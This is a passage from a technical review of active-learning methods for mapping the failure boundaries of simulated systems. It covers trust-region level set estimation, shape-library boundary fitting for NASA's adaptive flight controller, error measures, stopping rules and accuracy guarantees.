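Instead of mixing two rules at a constant rate, a tester can explore at the start and refine at the end. Moran and Morato (2025), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis*, argue that early exploration is necessary for finding separate failure regions. Their method gives every candidate two scores, its closeness to the threshold and its uncertainty σ. It discards any candidate that another one beats on one score without losing on the other. It then rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 among the remaining candidates, and chooses the one with the smallest value of

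√((1 − w)(1 − closeness)² + w(1 − uncertainty)²).

The weight w starts at 1, where only uncertainty counts, and falls steadily to 0, where only closeness counts.

The three candidates used earlier to compare selection rules had predictions of 0.1 ± 0.2, 0.5 ± 0.6 and 2.0 ± 1.2 metres from the threshold. None beats another on both scores, so the method keeps all three. If the predictions stayed the same, it would choose the third candidate for roughly the first quarter of the schedule, the second for most of the rest, and the first at the end. A fixed rule such as straddle would choose the same candidate throughout.

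Moran and Morato also propose an adaptive version, which explores more while the estimated failure probability is still changing and refines once it has settled. On a varied set of test problems, their adaptive strategies met every accuracy target within the budget, whereas how well the standard rules performed depended on the problem. But the estimate can settle while a failure region remains unsampled, so the search may switch to refinement when it should keep exploring. The fixed schedule at least guarantees a period of exploration, regardless of early results.

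### Searching with many parameters

With dozens or hundreds of parameters, the space is too large to explore everywhere. The straddle score is almost constant across it, so choosing points by that score is much like choosing them at random. *Trust-region level set estimation* (TRLSE), which Ngo and colleagues presented at AISTATS in 2026, addresses this by dividing the work between local searches and a global one.

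The method maintains a set of small boxes, called trust regions, often about 50 of them, and fits a separate Gaussian process to the runs in and around each box. In every round it does the following:

1. It moves each box's centre to the point in the box where the local prediction is closest to the threshold.
2. It enlarges boxes that seem to contain the boundary and shrinks the others.
3. It discards any box that has shrunk to less than half its starting volume. To place a new one, it uses a Gaussian process fitted to all the runs, and takes the point outside the existing boxes with the highest straddle score. The tester makes a run there.
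4. It compares the local straddle scores in all the boxes and chooses one more run at the highest.

For step 2, the method finds the lowest lower limit l and the highest upper limit u of the 95 per cent intervals inside the box. The penalty is

Φ(1.96 × |l + u − 2t| / (u − l)),

which is 0.5 when the threshold t lies midway between l and u, and approaches 1 when it lies far outside. If a box in the vehicle example has limits of 6 and 14 metres, the penalty is 0.5, and the standard settings multiply its volume by 1.76. If the limits are 2 and 8 metres, the box almost certainly contains only successes, and its volume shrinks to 24 per cent. A box at the starting volume would then be discarded at once.

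The third step provides the coverage. When Ngo and colleagues placed new boxes at random instead, the results were about the same with 10 parameters but much worse with 100. In a two-parameter example, five new boxes revealed a stretch of boundary in the middle of the space in a single round and raised the share of the target region identified on the map from 75 to 89 per cent.

Ngo and colleagues compared TRLSE with random choice, straddle and HLSE (an older method based on neural networks) on eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 for a perfect map. TRLSE had the highest average F1 over the whole search on six problems. At the end of the search, it had the highest F1 on five problems and tied with HLSE on another. On the problems with 1,000 parameters, HLSE ran out of memory and straddle found almost none of the target region.

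Those results are less reassuring about small failure regions. The target region filled at least 20 per cent of the space in seven of the eight problems. In the eighth, a vehicle design problem with 124 parameters, it filled 3.3 per cent, and plain straddle beat TRLSE on both measures. One problem cannot establish a pattern, but this is the only one of the eight that resembles a search for rare failures.

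A method can also outperform the alternatives and still identify the target region poorly. On one of the problems with 1,000 parameters, TRLSE scored an F1 of 0.42, while labelling every point as part of the target region would have scored 0.33. With 200 parameters it reached 0.84, but the calculations took 16.5 hours, compared with 19 minutes for straddle.

TRLSE's labels outside the boxes are proven to become more accurate as it places more boxes, provided the performance measure behaves like a random draw from the surrogate's Gaussian process. Under that assumption, a small, isolated failure region in an otherwise smooth function is very unlikely, so the proof gives little assurance about the regions that are easiest to miss.

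### Dropping a parameter too early

Removing parameters that have no effect makes every later step easier. A sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much each parameter contributes to the variation in the results, is the usual way to identify them. But an analysis based on only a few initial runs may discard a parameter that matters if all the runs in some part of its range happen to have the same result. Later runs will then never test the conditions where that parameter has an effect.

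Suppose the vehicle's test has two more parameters, light and rain, and the camera also fails when light is in the darkest fifth of its range and rain is in the heaviest fifth of its range. This region fills 4 per cent of the space, so 25 random runs miss it 36 per cent of the time. When they do, light and rain would seem irrelevant. If the tester then fixes both at a clear midday, active learning will accurately map the failures across offset and heading but never reveal those in dark, wet conditions.

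A 2-factor design with five bins can cover four parameters in as few as 25 runs, and one of them must be dark and wet. He therefore considers a sensitivity analysis safer after an n-factor design, as long as the failure depends on no more than n parameters and is large enough to fill a bin. Even then, one failure among 25 runs may barely affect the analysis, so the tester should look at the individual failures before dropping any parameter. It also helps to keep varying the dropped parameters at random in later runs. If they are irrelevant, this does no harm, and if an unexpected failure occurs, the tester may have reason to bring one of them back.

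If a sensitivity analysis shows that the system responds to a parameter that should not matter, the design may have overlooked a risk. If the system does not respond to a parameter that should matter, He suggests looking for an error in the simulation or the system.

### When the ranges are unknown

All these methods search only within limits set by the tester, so they miss any failure region outside those limits. Very wide limits waste runs on conditions of no interest. *Active Expansion Sampling for Learning Feasible Domains in an Unbounded Input Space* (Chen and Fuge, 2017) avoids fixed limits by starting at one point and gradually expanding the explored area.

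Their method uses Gaussian process classification, in which the sign of a hidden function gives the label. For every candidate it calculates the probability that the predicted label is wrong by more than a margin ε,

Φ(−(|μ(x)| + ε) / σ(x)),

where μ and σ describe the hidden function. A point counts as explored if this probability is below a limit τ. As long as part of the predicted boundary is unexplored, the next run goes to where the boundary leaves the explored area, so the search follows the boundary around the region. Once it has explored the whole of the predicted boundary, it chooses the nearest unexplored point to the centre of the first successful runs. The explored area then expands outwards until it meets another region, and the search follows that region's boundary in turn.

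Chen and Fuge tested active expansion on a two-parameter function with three separate success regions, making 350 runs in each of 100 repetitions. It reached an average F1 of 0.90. The straddle rule reached 0.82 when its limits just enclosed the three regions, 0.71 when they enclosed twice that area, and 0.34 when they enclosed only a third of it. Poorly chosen limits therefore lowered the straddle rule's score by more than the 0.08 gap between the two methods when the limits were suitable.

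The method also has an accuracy guarantee for the explored area, but it is weak at the settings used in this test. With ε = 0.3, the limit τ was 0.35, so the chance of an error larger than ε could be as high as 35 per cent at any explored point. That is only slightly below the 38 per cent chance at points far from any run, where nothing is known. The search pattern contributed more to the good results than the guarantee did.

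Progress is slow at first because the method finishes one region before looking for the next. A tester who stops early may have mapped one region well but know nothing about the others. The expansion can also miss a region smaller than the distance between runs. A larger ε makes this less likely by shortening the steps, but it requires more runs. The tester must also choose the length scale in advance, because re-estimating it during the search tends to drive it towards zero.

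## Describing the boundary with shapes from a library

A surrogate model can label every point of the parameter space, but with more than three parameters nobody can see the whole map at once. In He's method, the surrogate averages a thousand dynamic trees, so a designer has to query it point by point to learn how the boundary moves when one setting changes. In the vehicle example, the formula offset + 0.2 × heading = 10 replaces the map of the whole right-hand corner. From it, a designer can see that 5 degrees of heading use up as much room as 1 metre of offset.

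He therefore adds a fitting step to active learning. An expert supplies a *shape library*, a short list of shapes the boundary may have, and the program chooses the shapes and dimensions that best fit the boundary found so far. The result might be "an ellipse with these axes", which a designer can compare with the boundary expected from the requirements. For example, an engineer may know what curve an aircraft's minimum airspeed should follow and want to know how far the curve moves when part of a wing is damaged. Test planners can also use such a description. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls a precise characterization of the boundary between critical and nominal conditions essential because it helps test methods select the most relevant scenarios.

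### Why separate limits cause false alarms

The usual way to describe a safe region is to give each quantity its own limits. Fault detection software on aircraft and in industrial plants uses such limits to classify each sensor reading, for example as "oil pressure too low", before a diagnosis program looks for the cause. The limits may differ between a cold engine and a hot one, but each still applies to a single sensor. Together they form a box in the space of all sensor readings.

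If the safe value of one reading depends on another, the true threshold surface is slanted or curved, so a box cannot match it. According to He, cautious limits then cause false alarms in safe conditions outside the box. Wider limits reduce the false alarms but miss real faults.

The vehicle's boundary is straight but slanted, so a box fits it badly. Suppose an alarm must catch every start that leads to failure, using one pair of limits for the offset and one for the heading. The largest box without failures allows an offset of up to 5 metres and a heading of up to 25 degrees to either side. It contains only 57 per cent of the successful starts, and the rest set off false alarms. If all starts are equally likely, about five alarms in six are false.

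If the surface is curved, the loss grows quickly as sensors are added. If the safe region is a disc, the largest box inside it covers 64 per cent of its area. The share falls to 11 per cent for a five-dimensional sphere and 0.4 per cent for a ten-dimensional one. He plans to develop a statistical method for deciding when box-shaped limits are no longer good enough.

### Where the shapes come from

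Physical laws and design rules often determine what kind of shape the boundary has but not its exact dimensions. For example, orbital mechanics makes the desired landing area for a spacecraft returning to Earth an ellipse. A US military standard uses polygonal boundaries to divide aircraft into levels of handling quality. For some adaptive flight controllers, a mathematical proof guarantees stability as long as the errors stay within a bound that depends on the controller's settings.

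The expert can also limit the dimensions of the shapes. A very large sphere looks flat from close by, so an upper limit on the radius helps the program distinguish spheres from planes.

He, in *MARGInS*, a set of slides on a NASA testing tool of that name, gives a fitted boundary for ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. Rearranged, it is

Δz = 37.68 × time + 0.0024 × s² + 128.7,

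where Δz is presumably the difference in height between the two aircraft, and s is another variable of the encounter. A designer can see that one more unit of time always moves the boundary by 37.68 in Δz, whatever the value of s, and that doubling s quadruples its contribution. The slides give no error for this fit.

### What counts as a good fit

The fitting step starts from a set X of points near the boundary. To build X, the program takes the points of a grid or a Latin hypercube sample and keeps those where the surrogate's prediction is close to 0.5, halfway between failure and success. This requires no more simulator runs. Dynamic trees give the same prediction for all points in a box, so X also depends partly on where the boxes are.

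He requires three things of a set of shapes S:

- Every point in X lies near some shape. (He calls this completeness.)
- Every part of every shape lies near some point in X. (He calls this summary.)
- The shapes differ from one another as much as possible. (He calls this minimality.)

The tests of completeness, minimality and summary are all needed. Only minimality rules out an extra shape that nearly duplicates a correct one, and only summary rules out an extra shape far from all the points.

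To turn these requirements into numbers, the program measures three average squared distances:

- C, from the points in X to the nearest shape
- L, from the points on the shapes to the nearest point in X
- M, from the points on each shape to the nearest other shape

The likelihood comes from a simple model of errors, in which each point in X started on a shape and moved off it at right angles by a normally distributed distance. If one also assumes that each point came from the shape nearest to it, the likelihood depends only on C. The prior favours shapes that are far apart. Multiplying the two gives the posterior probability of a set of shapes:

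P(S | X) ∝ exp(−λ_C C) × exp(−λ_M / M).

The cost includes summary as a separate loss term, λ_L L. In most of the tests, He set λ_C and λ_L to 1,000 and λ_M to 0.007, with every parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If all points lie 0.05 from their shape, they add 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to the cost. Two shapes that are 0.05 apart add a similar amount, 0.007 / 0.05² = 2.8.

The rescaling affects the result because it determines what counts as near. In the vehicle example, a distance of 0.05 means 0.8 metres of offset or 3 degrees of heading. Doubling the range of headings would halve the importance of a given heading error.

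The weights are also a matter of judgement. For 200 points with errors of 0.05, the error model implies a λ_C of 200 / (2 × 0.05²) = 40,000, which is 40 times the value He used. The formula's values are therefore not literal probabilities, but it is still a reasonable way to rank sets of shapes.

### Proposing shapes from a few points

To find shapes with a high posterior probability, He adapts RANSAC ("random sample consensus"), a method that Fischler and Bolles published in 1981 for fitting models to data with many outliers. An ordinary least-squares fit uses all the points, so if they come from two lines, it gives one line that matches neither. RANSAC instead picks just enough points to determine a shape, two for a line or three for a circle, and draws the shape through them. It repeats this many times and keeps the shape that fits the most points.

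He's version improves one shape at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. It picks the minimum number of points at random from X, favouring points far from the fixed shapes. A point at distance d from the nearest of them has a weight of 1 − exp(−γd²), where γ is a constant, so points that a fixed shape already explains seldom come up.
2. It calculates the shape that passes through the chosen points.
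3. It adds this shape to the fixed ones and calculates the cost of the whole set, λ_C C + λ_M / M.
4. It repeats these steps for every kind of shape in the library, and keeps the shape with the lowest cost.

It then moves on to the next shape in the set, and goes through the whole set many times.

How many random picks does this take? Suppose a fraction w of the points belong to the shape, and k points determine it. All k picks belong to it with probability w^k, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − w^k)^N. For a probability p of at least one success, the program needs

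N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − w^k).

For a line (k = 2) to which a quarter of the points belong, and p = 0.999, this gives 108 attempts. More complicated shapes need far more:

| Shape | Points needed (k) | Attempts if w = 0.25 | Attempts if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in two dimensions | 2 | 108 | 25 |
| Circle | 3 | 439 | 52 |
| Plane in five dimensions | 5 | about 7,100 | 218 |
| Sphere in five dimensions | 6 | about 28,300 | 439 |
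| Tilted ellipsoid in five dimensions | 20 | 7.6 trillion | 7.2 million |

Each attempt requires only a calculation, not a run of the simulator, so thousands of attempts are feasible, though trillions are not. Keeping the library simple helps keep the number of attempts manageable. For example, if an expert knows that an ellipsoid's axes are parallel to the parameter axes, k falls from 20 to 10.

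The formula underestimates how many attempts the program needs because it counts any k points from the right shape as a success, even when they are too close together to fit the shape accurately. Suppose two points from the same line lie 0.1 apart, but errors have moved one up by 0.05 and the other down by 0.05. The line through them is then off by 45 degrees.

After each pass, the program stores the current set of shapes, and He calculates 95 per cent intervals for the shapes' dimensions from the stored sets. The program keeps the best of many proposals at each step, whereas a true random sample from the posterior would sometimes include mediocre shapes. With more proposals per step, the stored shapes would become more alike and the intervals narrower, even with the same data. *Bayesian Statistics and Uncertainty Quantification for Safety Boundary Analysis in Complex Systems* describes the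 estimates from this approach as statistically sound, which is too strong for the intervals in the thesis.

### Choosing the number of shapes

The tester sets a maximum number of shapes, such as five, and the program fits every number up to it. He then compares the average loss for each number, giving more weight to sets with a high posterior probability. One example had two separate lines as the true boundaries. These are the costs of the best set found for each number of lines:

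| Lines | Total cost | Points far from shapes (λ_C C) | Shapes too similar (λ_M / M) | Shapes far from points (λ_L L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.55 | 65.85 | 0.00 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 3.03 | 2.67 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 2.22 | 2.56 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 8.65 | 1.81 | 6.25 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 14.72 | 2.01 | 10.47 | 2.24 |

A single line cuts across both true lines and is far from most of the points. Two lines reduce the penalty for distant points to 2.67, close to the 2.5 that random errors in the data would produce alone. A third line nearly duplicates one of the first two and lowers this penalty slightly more, but only by fitting the random errors, and the penalty for similar shapes outweighs the reduction.

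However, the penalty in the table does not match the printed formula. In the set of three lines, two are close together but the third is far from both, which should keep the average distance M large. By the formula, the penalty would be at most about 0.3 instead of 2.56. The total for three lines would then be about 2.9, slightly less than the total for two, so the method would choose the wrong number of lines. He's program presumably penalizes close pairs more heavily than the formula does. Other implementations should do the same, for example by averaging 1/distance² over the shapes.

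The method found the right number of shapes in all nine examples that He shows, which had between one and four lines or circles. These examples were easier than a real search in one respect, because He generated the 200 points in each directly from the true shapes, spread them along the whole boundary and added random errors of 0.05. They test only the fitting, not the active learning before it.

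Even so, the weights sometimes needed adjusting. In an example with four overlapping lines, the program misplaced one because the penalty pushed the lines apart. Reducing λ_M from 0.007 to 0.003 corrected this. He could see the error because he knew the true lines, but a tester with a real system would not know them. The tester could at least detect a fit that depends on the weights by trying several values and checking whether the shapes stay in place.

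### Tests on circles and spheres

He also tested the whole procedure, in which active learning has to find the boundary before the program can fit it. The first test had two circular failure regions of radius 0.2 in the unit square, centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). He made 126 initial runs and then 700 chosen by active learning, about one in ten of them using the ALC rule, which picks points to reduce the average variance. Only 74 points were close enough to the predicted boundary to use for fitting.

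The fit recovered one circle in all 25 attempts and the other in 5 of 25. The successful fits were accurate, with an average radius of 0.20 for both circles and average centres within about 0.025 of the true ones. In the failed attempts, some of the circle's dimensions ended up at the limits He had set, which the thesis attributes to the numerical optimizer. The random-sample procedure described above has no such optimizer, so the program in these tests may have worked differently.

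The 2015 paper and He's thesis describe the 25 attempts differently. According to the thesis, He ran the fit 25 times on the same 74 points, whereas the paper says each attempt had new initial simulator runs. If the thesis is right, the low success rate matters little, because the tester can repeat the fit without running the simulator and discard results that end at a limit. With a success rate of one in five, ten attempts have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. If the paper is right, four out of five searches failed, and repeating one takes another 826 runs.

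The estimates fit the thesis better. For the circle that the program always recovered, estimates of one coordinate of the centre averaged 0.289, with a standard deviation of about 0.005, whereas the true value was 0.3. Repeated fits to the same points would cluster around a wrong value like this, but twenty-five independent searches would do so only if the method were biased.

The results were worse in five dimensions, where He used two spheres of radius 0.3 as the failure regions and made 126 initial runs and 1,000 chosen ones. The fit recovered one sphere in 8 of 10 attempts and never recovered the other, from which He concludes that five dimensions need many more runs. But the points near the predicted boundary were split almost evenly between the spheres, with 77 of the 155 closer to the one the fit missed. The points may have been poorly spread around that sphere, or the optimizer may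 have failed again.

The individual fits of the sphere were also less accurate than their averages suggest. The average radius was 0.29, and every average coordinate of the centre was within 0.04 of the true value. However, the reported variances give each coordinate a standard deviation of between 0.07 and 0.10. Over five coordinates, this puts the centre of a typical fit about 0.2 from the true centre, which is two thirds of the radius. A sphere of the right size that is 0.2 out of place covers only about 43 per cent of the true failure region, so a designer who relied on one such fit would treat more than half of that region as safe.

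### NASA's adaptive flight controller

The main application in He's work was NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS), which has flown on a manned F-15. Three neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, keep learning during the flight and adjust the control signals after damage, such as a stuck rudder. In the simulation, a run succeeds if the aircraft stays stable for 20 seconds after being damaged.

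The true boundaries in the full simulation's 11-parameter space are unknown, so He could not check a fit there. To make checking possible, He kept only five parameters: the controller gains for the three axes (w_p, w_q and w_r), the lateral stick gain K and a damping coefficient ζ. Running every combination of eight values of each took 32,768 runs, of which 7,992 succeeded. Active learning then started afresh with 1,000 initial runs and chose 5,000 more, which left 485 points near the predicted boundary for fitting.

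The design of the controller suggested the form of one boundary:

((w_p − x₀) / φ₁)² + ((w_q − φ₂ − y₀) / φ₃)² = 0.6 − K.

Here x₀ and y₀ are known constants of the design, and the program estimates φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. For any fixed K, this is an ellipse in the two gains. The whole surface is a paraboloid, shaped like a bowl, although he calls it spherical. The ellipse shrinks as the stick gain K rises. Its axes are half as long at K = 0.5 as at K = 0.2, and at K = 0.6 it disappears. A designer can use this description, which would be hard to extract from 32,768 separate results.

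The 2015 paper gives a slightly different formula, with a third term for the yaw gain and a multiple of ζ in place of 0.6. So the right form was not entirely obvious, even with good knowledge of the design.

As evidence of accuracy, He plots the fitted surface with the boundary from the grid, but does not report the distance between them. The grid is too coarse to confirm a very precise fit, because its values are a seventh of each parameter's range apart. Active learning used 18 per cent as many runs as the grid. He does not report how well the same formula would fit 6,000 evenly spread runs, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to active learning and how much to knowing the formula in advance.

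### When the library lacks the right shape

The program always returns the best shapes in the library, even if none of them is right. In a typical case, a simplified analysis predicts a straight boundary, but the real one bends away because some effect reaches its limit. The wedges between the two boundaries can be dangerous because the formula labels them as safe.

Suppose the vehicle drifts outwards by 0.2 metres per degree only up to a heading of 20 degrees, and by 0.4 metres for each degree beyond that. The largest safe offset is still 6 metres at 20 degrees, but at 30 degrees it is 2 metres instead of 4. If the library contains only straight lines, a least-squares fit to the whole right-hand boundary gives 5.5 metres at 20 degrees and 2.5 metres at 30. At 20 degrees, the middle of the boundary, the line is half a metre too low, so it labels some safe starts as failures. At 30 degrees,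 the end of the boundary, it labels starts between 2 and 2.5 metres as safe although they fail.

Two lines would follow the bend more closely, but each would continue beyond it into areas with no boundary points, which increases the loss. A library with polygons would avoid this.

A poor fit usually leaves a pattern in the errors. In this example, between 15 and 25 degrees the true boundary is further out than the line, and on both sides of that range it is further in. Besides looking for such a pattern, the tester can label all the runs made so far with the formula and count the failures that it labels as successes. Neither check needs new runs. If the formula fails them, the tester can still use the surrogate's map or ask the expert for another shape.

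### When there are too few points, or all on one side

In He's three tests of the whole procedure, the runs close enough to the boundary to help with the fitting made up only 9 per cent of the total for the circles, 14 per cent for the spheres and 8 per cent for the flight controller. These figures seem to count only actual runs. The method also allows points to be taken from a dense grid of the surrogate's predictions, which would give the program more points to fit. The added points would contain no new information about the system, but they would describe the predicted boundary more evenly.

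It also matters where the points lie. Suppose a search has found only a 60-degree arc of a circle of radius 0.2. The arc deviates from a straight line by at most 0.027, so with errors of 0.05, a line and circles of many sizes would fit about equally well. One run on the far side of a proposed circle could rule out most of them.

He's procedure has no way to choose that run, because the selection rule uses only the surrogate. The program fits shapes at intervals, such as every 100 runs, or at the end. In 2012, He suggested using the fitted shapes to choose runs, and in 2015 listed this again as future work. The loss makes the problem slightly worse, because it penalizes any part of a shape that has no points nearby, including the undiscovered part of a true circle.

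Using the shapes to choose some of the runs would probably save the most when the expert is confident of the form. It would also directly test the expert's assumption, since a wrong shape makes wrong predictions in untested regions. But the shapes should not determine every run, because a wrong one could then lead the search away from the real boundary.

### Boxes, support vector surfaces and exact regions

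Boxes are still the easiest description to use, because an operator can check each limit separately. An earlier NASA tool, Margins, searches for sets of parameter ranges that approximate the boundary. He, Yu and colleagues argue in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* that richer shapes give designers more detailed feedback than boxes, and *A framework for the analysis of adaptive systems using bayesian statistics* (2020) also presents them as easy to understand. That is plausible for a plane or an ellipse, but the tests by He and colleagues measured only how well the program recovers known shapes, not whether designers understand a system better with them.

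A support vector machine, as Betti and colleagues use it, needs no library and can follow a boundary of almost any form. Its formula is a sum of bumps around individual runs, though, and hard to interpret. In five dimensions, the descriptions differ greatly in length:

| Description | Numbers needed in five dimensions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 10 | Cannot follow slanted or curved boundaries |
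| Sphere | 6 | Wrong if the boundary has another form |
| Tilted ellipsoid | 20 | Needs many well-spread points |
| Support vector surface with 100 support vectors | about 600 | Hard for a person to read |

Computers can handle long formulas, and he notes that splines and similar approximations may suit software that only has to decide whether a system is inside the safe region. Shapes are worth the extra assumptions mainly when a person has to judge the result. It also helps to fit both a flexible surface and a shape, since a large disagreement between them shows where the shape may be wrong.

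For a neural network on its own, a tester can sometimes calculate the regions instead of estimating them from samples. *SyReNN* (2021) does this for a network that advises pilots how to turn when another aircraft approaches. It shows which of five pieces of advice the network gives for every relative position in the diagram, so no region can fall between samples. The paper points out that sampling cannot guarantee this, because nobody can know in advance how densely to sample. But the calculation requires the network's weights, and it covers only the advice, not what happens to the aircraft afterwards. When success depends on a whole simulated flight, as with the IFCS, the tester still has to find the boundary from runs.

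## When to stop and how far to trust the map

Researchers can measure a map's error on a test function because they know the true boundary. Someone testing a real system has to decide when to stop and what to use the map for without knowing the true boundary, and both decisions depend on which errors matter.

### Error measures that disagree

The *misclassified volume* is the share of the parameter space that the map mislabels. *F1*, the score used in several comparisons above, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of predicted failures that are real, and recall is the share of real failures that the map predicts. The *largest distance* is the greatest gap between any point on either boundary, true or estimated, and the nearest point on the other. If the tester has fitted a shape, its dimensions can also be wrong.

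Suppose three maps of the vehicle's failures have different faults. Map A has the right-hand line exactly right but lacks the left-hand failure region. Map B has both regions but predicts failure from 9 metres instead of 10, and map C predicts it only from 11. With each parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their errors are:

| Map | Misclassified volume | F1 | Failures labelled as safe | Largest distance |
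|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one region missing | 4.2% | 0.67 | 50% | 1.00 |
| B: too cautious | 4.7% | 0.78 | none | 0.08 |
| C: too generous | 3.6% | 0.72 | 44% | 0.08 |

Map C has the smallest misclassified volume and map B the largest, although C labels almost half of the failures as safe and B labels none of them as safe. B has the highest F1 score. The largest distance reveals the missing region in A but doesn't distinguish B from C. The only line in A would have zero error in its shape dimensions.

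F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. If successes are the positives, all three maps score above 0.97 and B scores lowest. A high F1 for a large target region is therefore weak evidence of how well a method maps rare failures.

A tester can also weight errors by their consequences. Zanette and colleagues prove that if a false "safe" is weighted 39 times as heavily as a false "failure", labelling a point safe only with at least 97.5 per cent confidence minimizes the expected weighted error. With those weights, B's total error is one-thirtieth of C's.

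All these measures require knowing the true boundary. If a simulation is fast enough, researchers can find the boundary by running every point on a grid. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) did this in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, for a learned controller that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. They simulated all 1,152 combinations of six test settings once. They could then measure an adaptive search by its *boundary coverage*, the share it had tested of all the successful points next to a failure.

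### Stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. A tester who wants to stop earlier, or to know whether the budget was large enough, needs a rule that depends on the results.

Stability rules stop the search when new runs hardly change the map. The tester can count how many points in a fixed sample change labels after each refit, or follow the estimated share of failures. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) uses the last few estimates and stops when

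(largest − smallest) / smallest

is below a chosen tolerance. Estimates of 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4 per cent give 2.4 per cent, which would satisfy a tolerance of 3 per cent.

An estimate can also settle on a wrong value. If the search has found only the vehicle's right-hand failure region, the estimated share settles near 4.2 per cent, half the true value. Moustapha and colleagues warn that stability rules often stop the search too early when the first surrogate is very inaccurate. The usual remedy is to require stability over two or three rounds, sometimes as many as ten. This guards against stopping when the estimate has paused by chance, but it does not help find the missing failures if every new run lands on the right.

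In their benchmark of 20 problems, Moustapha and colleagues compared the stability rule with a stricter one, which calculates the result once with all predictions raised by two standard deviations and once with all lowered by two, and stops the search when the two results nearly agree. The stricter rule gave more accurate answers, but the stability rule used fewer runs and ranked higher when both runs and accuracy counted. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023) describes a search that settled early on a slightly wrong answer for a system with several components, and calls for more robust stopping rules.

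Ambiguity rules stop the search when no label is in doubt. A common version requires |μ − t| / σ to exceed 2 at every candidate point, so that each label has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of being wrong. Moustapha and colleagues call this extremely conservative. If results are noisy, the search may never stop, because points where g is very close to the threshold stay in doubt after any reasonable number of runs. In the experiments of *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, requiring every point to be classified usually failed to stop the search before the budget ran out.

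The same rule can also stop the search too early. In the untested left-hand corner described earlier, the ratio is (10 − 3) / 3, or about 2.3, so the corner counts as settled.

One way to handle borderline points is the (ε,δ) method, which labels a point "undetermined" if g probably lies within ε/2 of the threshold. At every point, it takes the smallest of three probabilities: that g is above the threshold, that it is below, and that it is outside this margin. The search stops when these minimums add up to 0.01 or less over all points, which means an average of at most 0.000025 on a grid of 400 points. If the surrogate's probabilities are right, all the labels are then correct with at least 99 per cent probability.

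The method also gives a lower limit for F1. With 100 points labelled as above the threshold and 10 as undetermined, F1 is at least 200/210, or 0.95. In the experiments, the search stopped after F1 had levelled off, usually later than necessary. An older rule draws many possible functions from the surrogate, calculates F1 for each, and stops the search when 95 per cent of the values exceed a target. With a target of 0.95, this rule sometimes stopped the search while F1 was still rising, and the true F1 tended to be below the target.

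*Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) measured how often a model-based stopping rule accepts a map that misses a failure region. The test problems had four known ways of failing and 2 to 100 parameters. The rule adds up the probabilities of a wrong label, divides the sum by the number of predicted failures, and stops when the result is at most 2 per cent in two successive rounds.

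In 198 of the 1,660 searches, the surrogate had found less than half of at least one failure region. Of these, 17 met the rule, with estimated failure probabilities 11 to 62 per cent too low, and the other 181 used up their budgets. Of the 1,462 searches without such a gap, 470 met the rule and 992 used up their budgets. About one in 29 of the maps that met the rule was therefore badly incomplete, and most searches without such a gap never met it. A tester cannot judge the quality of a map solely by whether its search met the rule.

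### Guarantees and their assumptions

The Level Set Estimation (LSE) algorithm, whose selection rule is described above, stops when it has labelled every point. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013) proved in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a label can then be wrong only where g is within a tolerance ε of the threshold. With ε = 0.5 metres, the algorithm may label a vehicle run that reaches 10.4 metres a success, but not one that reaches 10.6 metres.

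The half-metre tolerance applies to the performance measure, not to the position of the boundary. The boundary could be off by 2.5 degrees of heading without violating the guarantee where the vehicle's distance rises by 0.2 metres per degree, and by 10 degrees where it rises by only 0.05 metres per degree.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- The set of points to label is finite.
- The function g is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance function, including the length scale, the tester knows.
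- The noise is normal and independent from run to run.

It also needs wide intervals. On a grid of N points, the interval after n runs must extend √β standard deviations to each side, where

β = 2 log(N π² n² / (6δ)).

For 1,000 points and δ = 0.05, √β is 4.6 at the first run and 6.3 at the hundredth. Gotovos and colleagues considered these values too conservative and used 3 in their experiments. The theorem does not cover that choice, and 1.96 is even further below the values it requires.

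Ngo and colleagues removed the need for a grid with a guarantee for the floored rule that covers every point of a continuous space. The guarantee gives a probability for each point separately, so at 95 per cent confidence per point, some labels on the map are probably wrong. Halving the tolerance more than quadruples the number of runs the proof requires. The long-run guarantee of Zanette and colleagues does not require a correct surrogate, but it gives no accuracy figure for a map made from 200 runs.

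Pairs of runs with opposite results give a different kind of guarantee. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D black box Classifier Functions* (Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to follow a boundary in two dimensions. EDGE starts from one success and one failure and repeatedly bisects the line between them until it has a success and a failure less than ε apart. Each new run is one step ahead, at distance ε from both the latest success and the latest failure, and replaces whichever of the two has the same result. The current pair is therefore never more than ε apart, and the boundary must pass between them because one run succeeded and the other failed.

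On one test function, EDGE with ε = 0.1 needed 973 runs, compared with 14,641 for a grid of the same spacing. Halving ε doubled the runs for EDGE and quadrupled them for the grid. Goutham and colleagues measured error as the average distance from the sampled points to the true boundary and from the boundary back to the points, so a few accurate points in one place would not give a low error. EDGE and the grid were about equally accurate. An active learner based on a support vector machine had an average error eight times as large after 973 runs, but it used the software's default kernel settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

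Every point that EDGE reports as near the boundary is guaranteed to be near it, but parts of the boundary may have no sampled point nearby. The walk can step over a spike of failures narrower than ε, and because it ends when it returns to its starting point, it can also miss separate failure regions. It would find both regions in the vehicle example, because when the boundary meets the edge of the parameter space, EDGE follows the edge through the successes until it meets another failure. It would miss a round failure region in the middle of the space. EDGE also assumes that repeated runs give the same result, and it has no obvious extension to three parameters, where the boundary is a surface and there is no single direction to walk in.

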